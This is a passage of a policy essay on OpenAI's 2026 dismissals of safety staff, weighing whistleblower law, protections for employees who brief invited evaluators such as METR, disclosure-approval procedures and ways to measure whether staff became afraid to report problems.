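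Wang is accused of reading information, not disclosing it. If OpenAI had left the inbox open to her, *Van Buren* suggests that she didn't commit a federal computer crime by using it, but an employer can fire someone for conduct that isn't criminal. She would also need to show that her safety concerns contributed to the decision to fire her.

The senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 had a different legal problem. KFGO reports that she had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, and that OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". She had objected inside the company, as whistleblower laws generally allow, but releasing erotica for adults isn't obviously illegal or catastrophic. The October researchers worked on dangers much closer to those that SB 53 covers, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to the people they allegedly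 told. In both cases OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to safety, and the public can't check it.

### Should staff be free to talk to an invited evaluator?

Bullock's view of private groups is supported by good reasons in general. An employee could choose a sympathetic friend who has weak security, owes the company no confidentiality and can't fix the problem. A model's design could then reach a competitor or a foreign government. OpenAI had a particular reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

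These reasons are weaker when the company has invited the evaluator, because the company has chosen whom to trust and can set confidentiality terms before any work begins. The evaluator also depends on employees to learn what the company hasn't shown it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI selected the first transcripts, and METR and Redwood got the rest only after questioning how it had selected them. If employees who know that a sample is incomplete could be fired for saying so before the evaluator asks, the company can limit what evaluators learn without openly refusing them anything.

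A contract can protect evaluators without protecting the employee who answers their questions. The legal safe harbor that Charnock and colleagues propose, for example, would stop a developer from suing evaluators for good-faith work but not from firing that employee.

A company could reasonably object that its invitation to an evaluator has limits. OpenAI asked METR to examine a particular incident, but a liaison may know about many unrelated projects. If the law protected everything an employee told METR, developers might invite fewer evaluators or appoint liaisons who say as little as possible.

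A narrower rule could protect employees who use an agreed channel to send named evaluators information they reasonably believe is relevant to the agreed investigation. It would probably cover Korbak's working messages to METR if they stayed within the investigation's scope, but probably not private Signal chats with Greenblatt, even though Redwood had supplied one of the three investigators.

Existing laws offer some models for this. The EU Whistleblower Directive lets an employer use an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has the authority to investigate misconduct. METR took no payment from OpenAI and worked independently, so a court might decide it wasn't working for the company. Congress or a state could avoid that argument by naming invited evaluators in the statute.

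### Would clearer procedures have changed the outcome?

OpenAI says its policies were already clear, so another general rule about sensitive information might have changed little. A liaison needs more specific instructions. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could have let Korbak freely share transcripts from the agreed dates and explain how the company had collected them. It could have required approval before sharing diagrams of its monitoring systems, and prohibited sharing details of how it designs its models.

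Such categories won't settle every case, so a liaison would sometimes have to ask. An evaluator can't easily judge whether monitoring has gaps without knowing how the company's systems fit together, and the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure was reportedly part of the dispute.

Someone with the authority to approve disclosures could have decided which details to remove, but Balesni seems to have relied on his own judgment. Written approval would have given him proof that OpenAI had cleared the material, and asking for it would have given OpenAI a chance to stop him. However, an approver can hold back facts because they are embarrassing, so evaluators should see a list of refusals with reasons. The approver should also have to answer within a day or so, because METR's investigators had only six days on site and a slow approval could have used up most of that time.

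Neither measure would have helped Wang, because the charge against her did not involve evaluators. An independent reviewer could have checked whether she asked IT to close her access and when she last opened the inbox. The reviewer could also have read OpenAI's evidence in confidence and compared these dismissals with how the company had treated similar violations. A review would be useful only before a dismissal, or soon afterwards while the employee still receives a salary.

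If Korbak and OpenAI misunderstood each other about what he could tell METR, specific rules and a quick approval process might well have saved his job. They would have made little difference if he knowingly broke the rules, or if OpenAI wanted to remove him for another reason. A reviewer might have been able to tell these cases apart. Even a finding in OpenAI's favor would have given colleagues more than the company's word that it hadn't punished anyone for raising concerns.

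### Did the dismissals frighten other employees?

The three wrote in their letter that communications about the dismissals were making current staff "afraid to speak". Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". These claims come from former employees in a dispute with OpenAI. But frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm them in public, so silence from the remaining staff is weak evidence that they feel safe. The research leader's memo is also weak evidence that OpenAI did not retaliate, since a company would say much the same either way.

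Later resignations would be hard to interpret because safety leaders had been leaving OpenAI for years. The Next Web reports that the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October when the team's leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Linking a departure to the October 2026 dismissals would require the person's own explanation or a clear increase over the earlier rate of departures.

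The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, which published another assessment of the company later in October and was included in the agreements OpenAI signed in November. Those agreements offered less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason. METR may know whether Korbak told it anything unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR. It has to consider its confidentiality obligations and its future access.

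Employees can be afraid and still report problems, as many of the security researchers in the 2016 survey did. Finding out whether reporting changed at OpenAI would require the company's records of internal reports from before and after October 1. OpenAI should have some of these records, because SB 53 requires it to run an anonymous reporting channel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI received 25 signed and 5 anonymous reports in the quarter before the dismissals, and 8 signed and 22 anonymous reports in the quarter after. The shift would be good evidence that many employees had become afraid to let managers know who they were, but not that employees were reporting less, because the total stayed at 30.

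A fall in the total would be harder to interpret, because employees might have seen fewer problems. One could instead measure the share of automatically detected serious problems that employees also reported. If they had reported 30 of 50 such problems before the dismissals and 12 of 20 afterwards, the share would be unchanged at 60 percent. If they had reported only 15 of 50 afterwards, they would be missing or withholding more. However, OpenAI introduced new monitors in the same period, and these might detect problems that no employee could have noticed. A fair comparison should therefore include only problems that the old monitors would also have caught.

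Employees may also stop reporting because they think nobody will act. The House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the company's newest models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Someone outside the company could help distinguish this discouragement from fear of dismissal by interviewing employees confidentially about the last problem they noticed, whom they told, and what they expected to happen if they spoke up.
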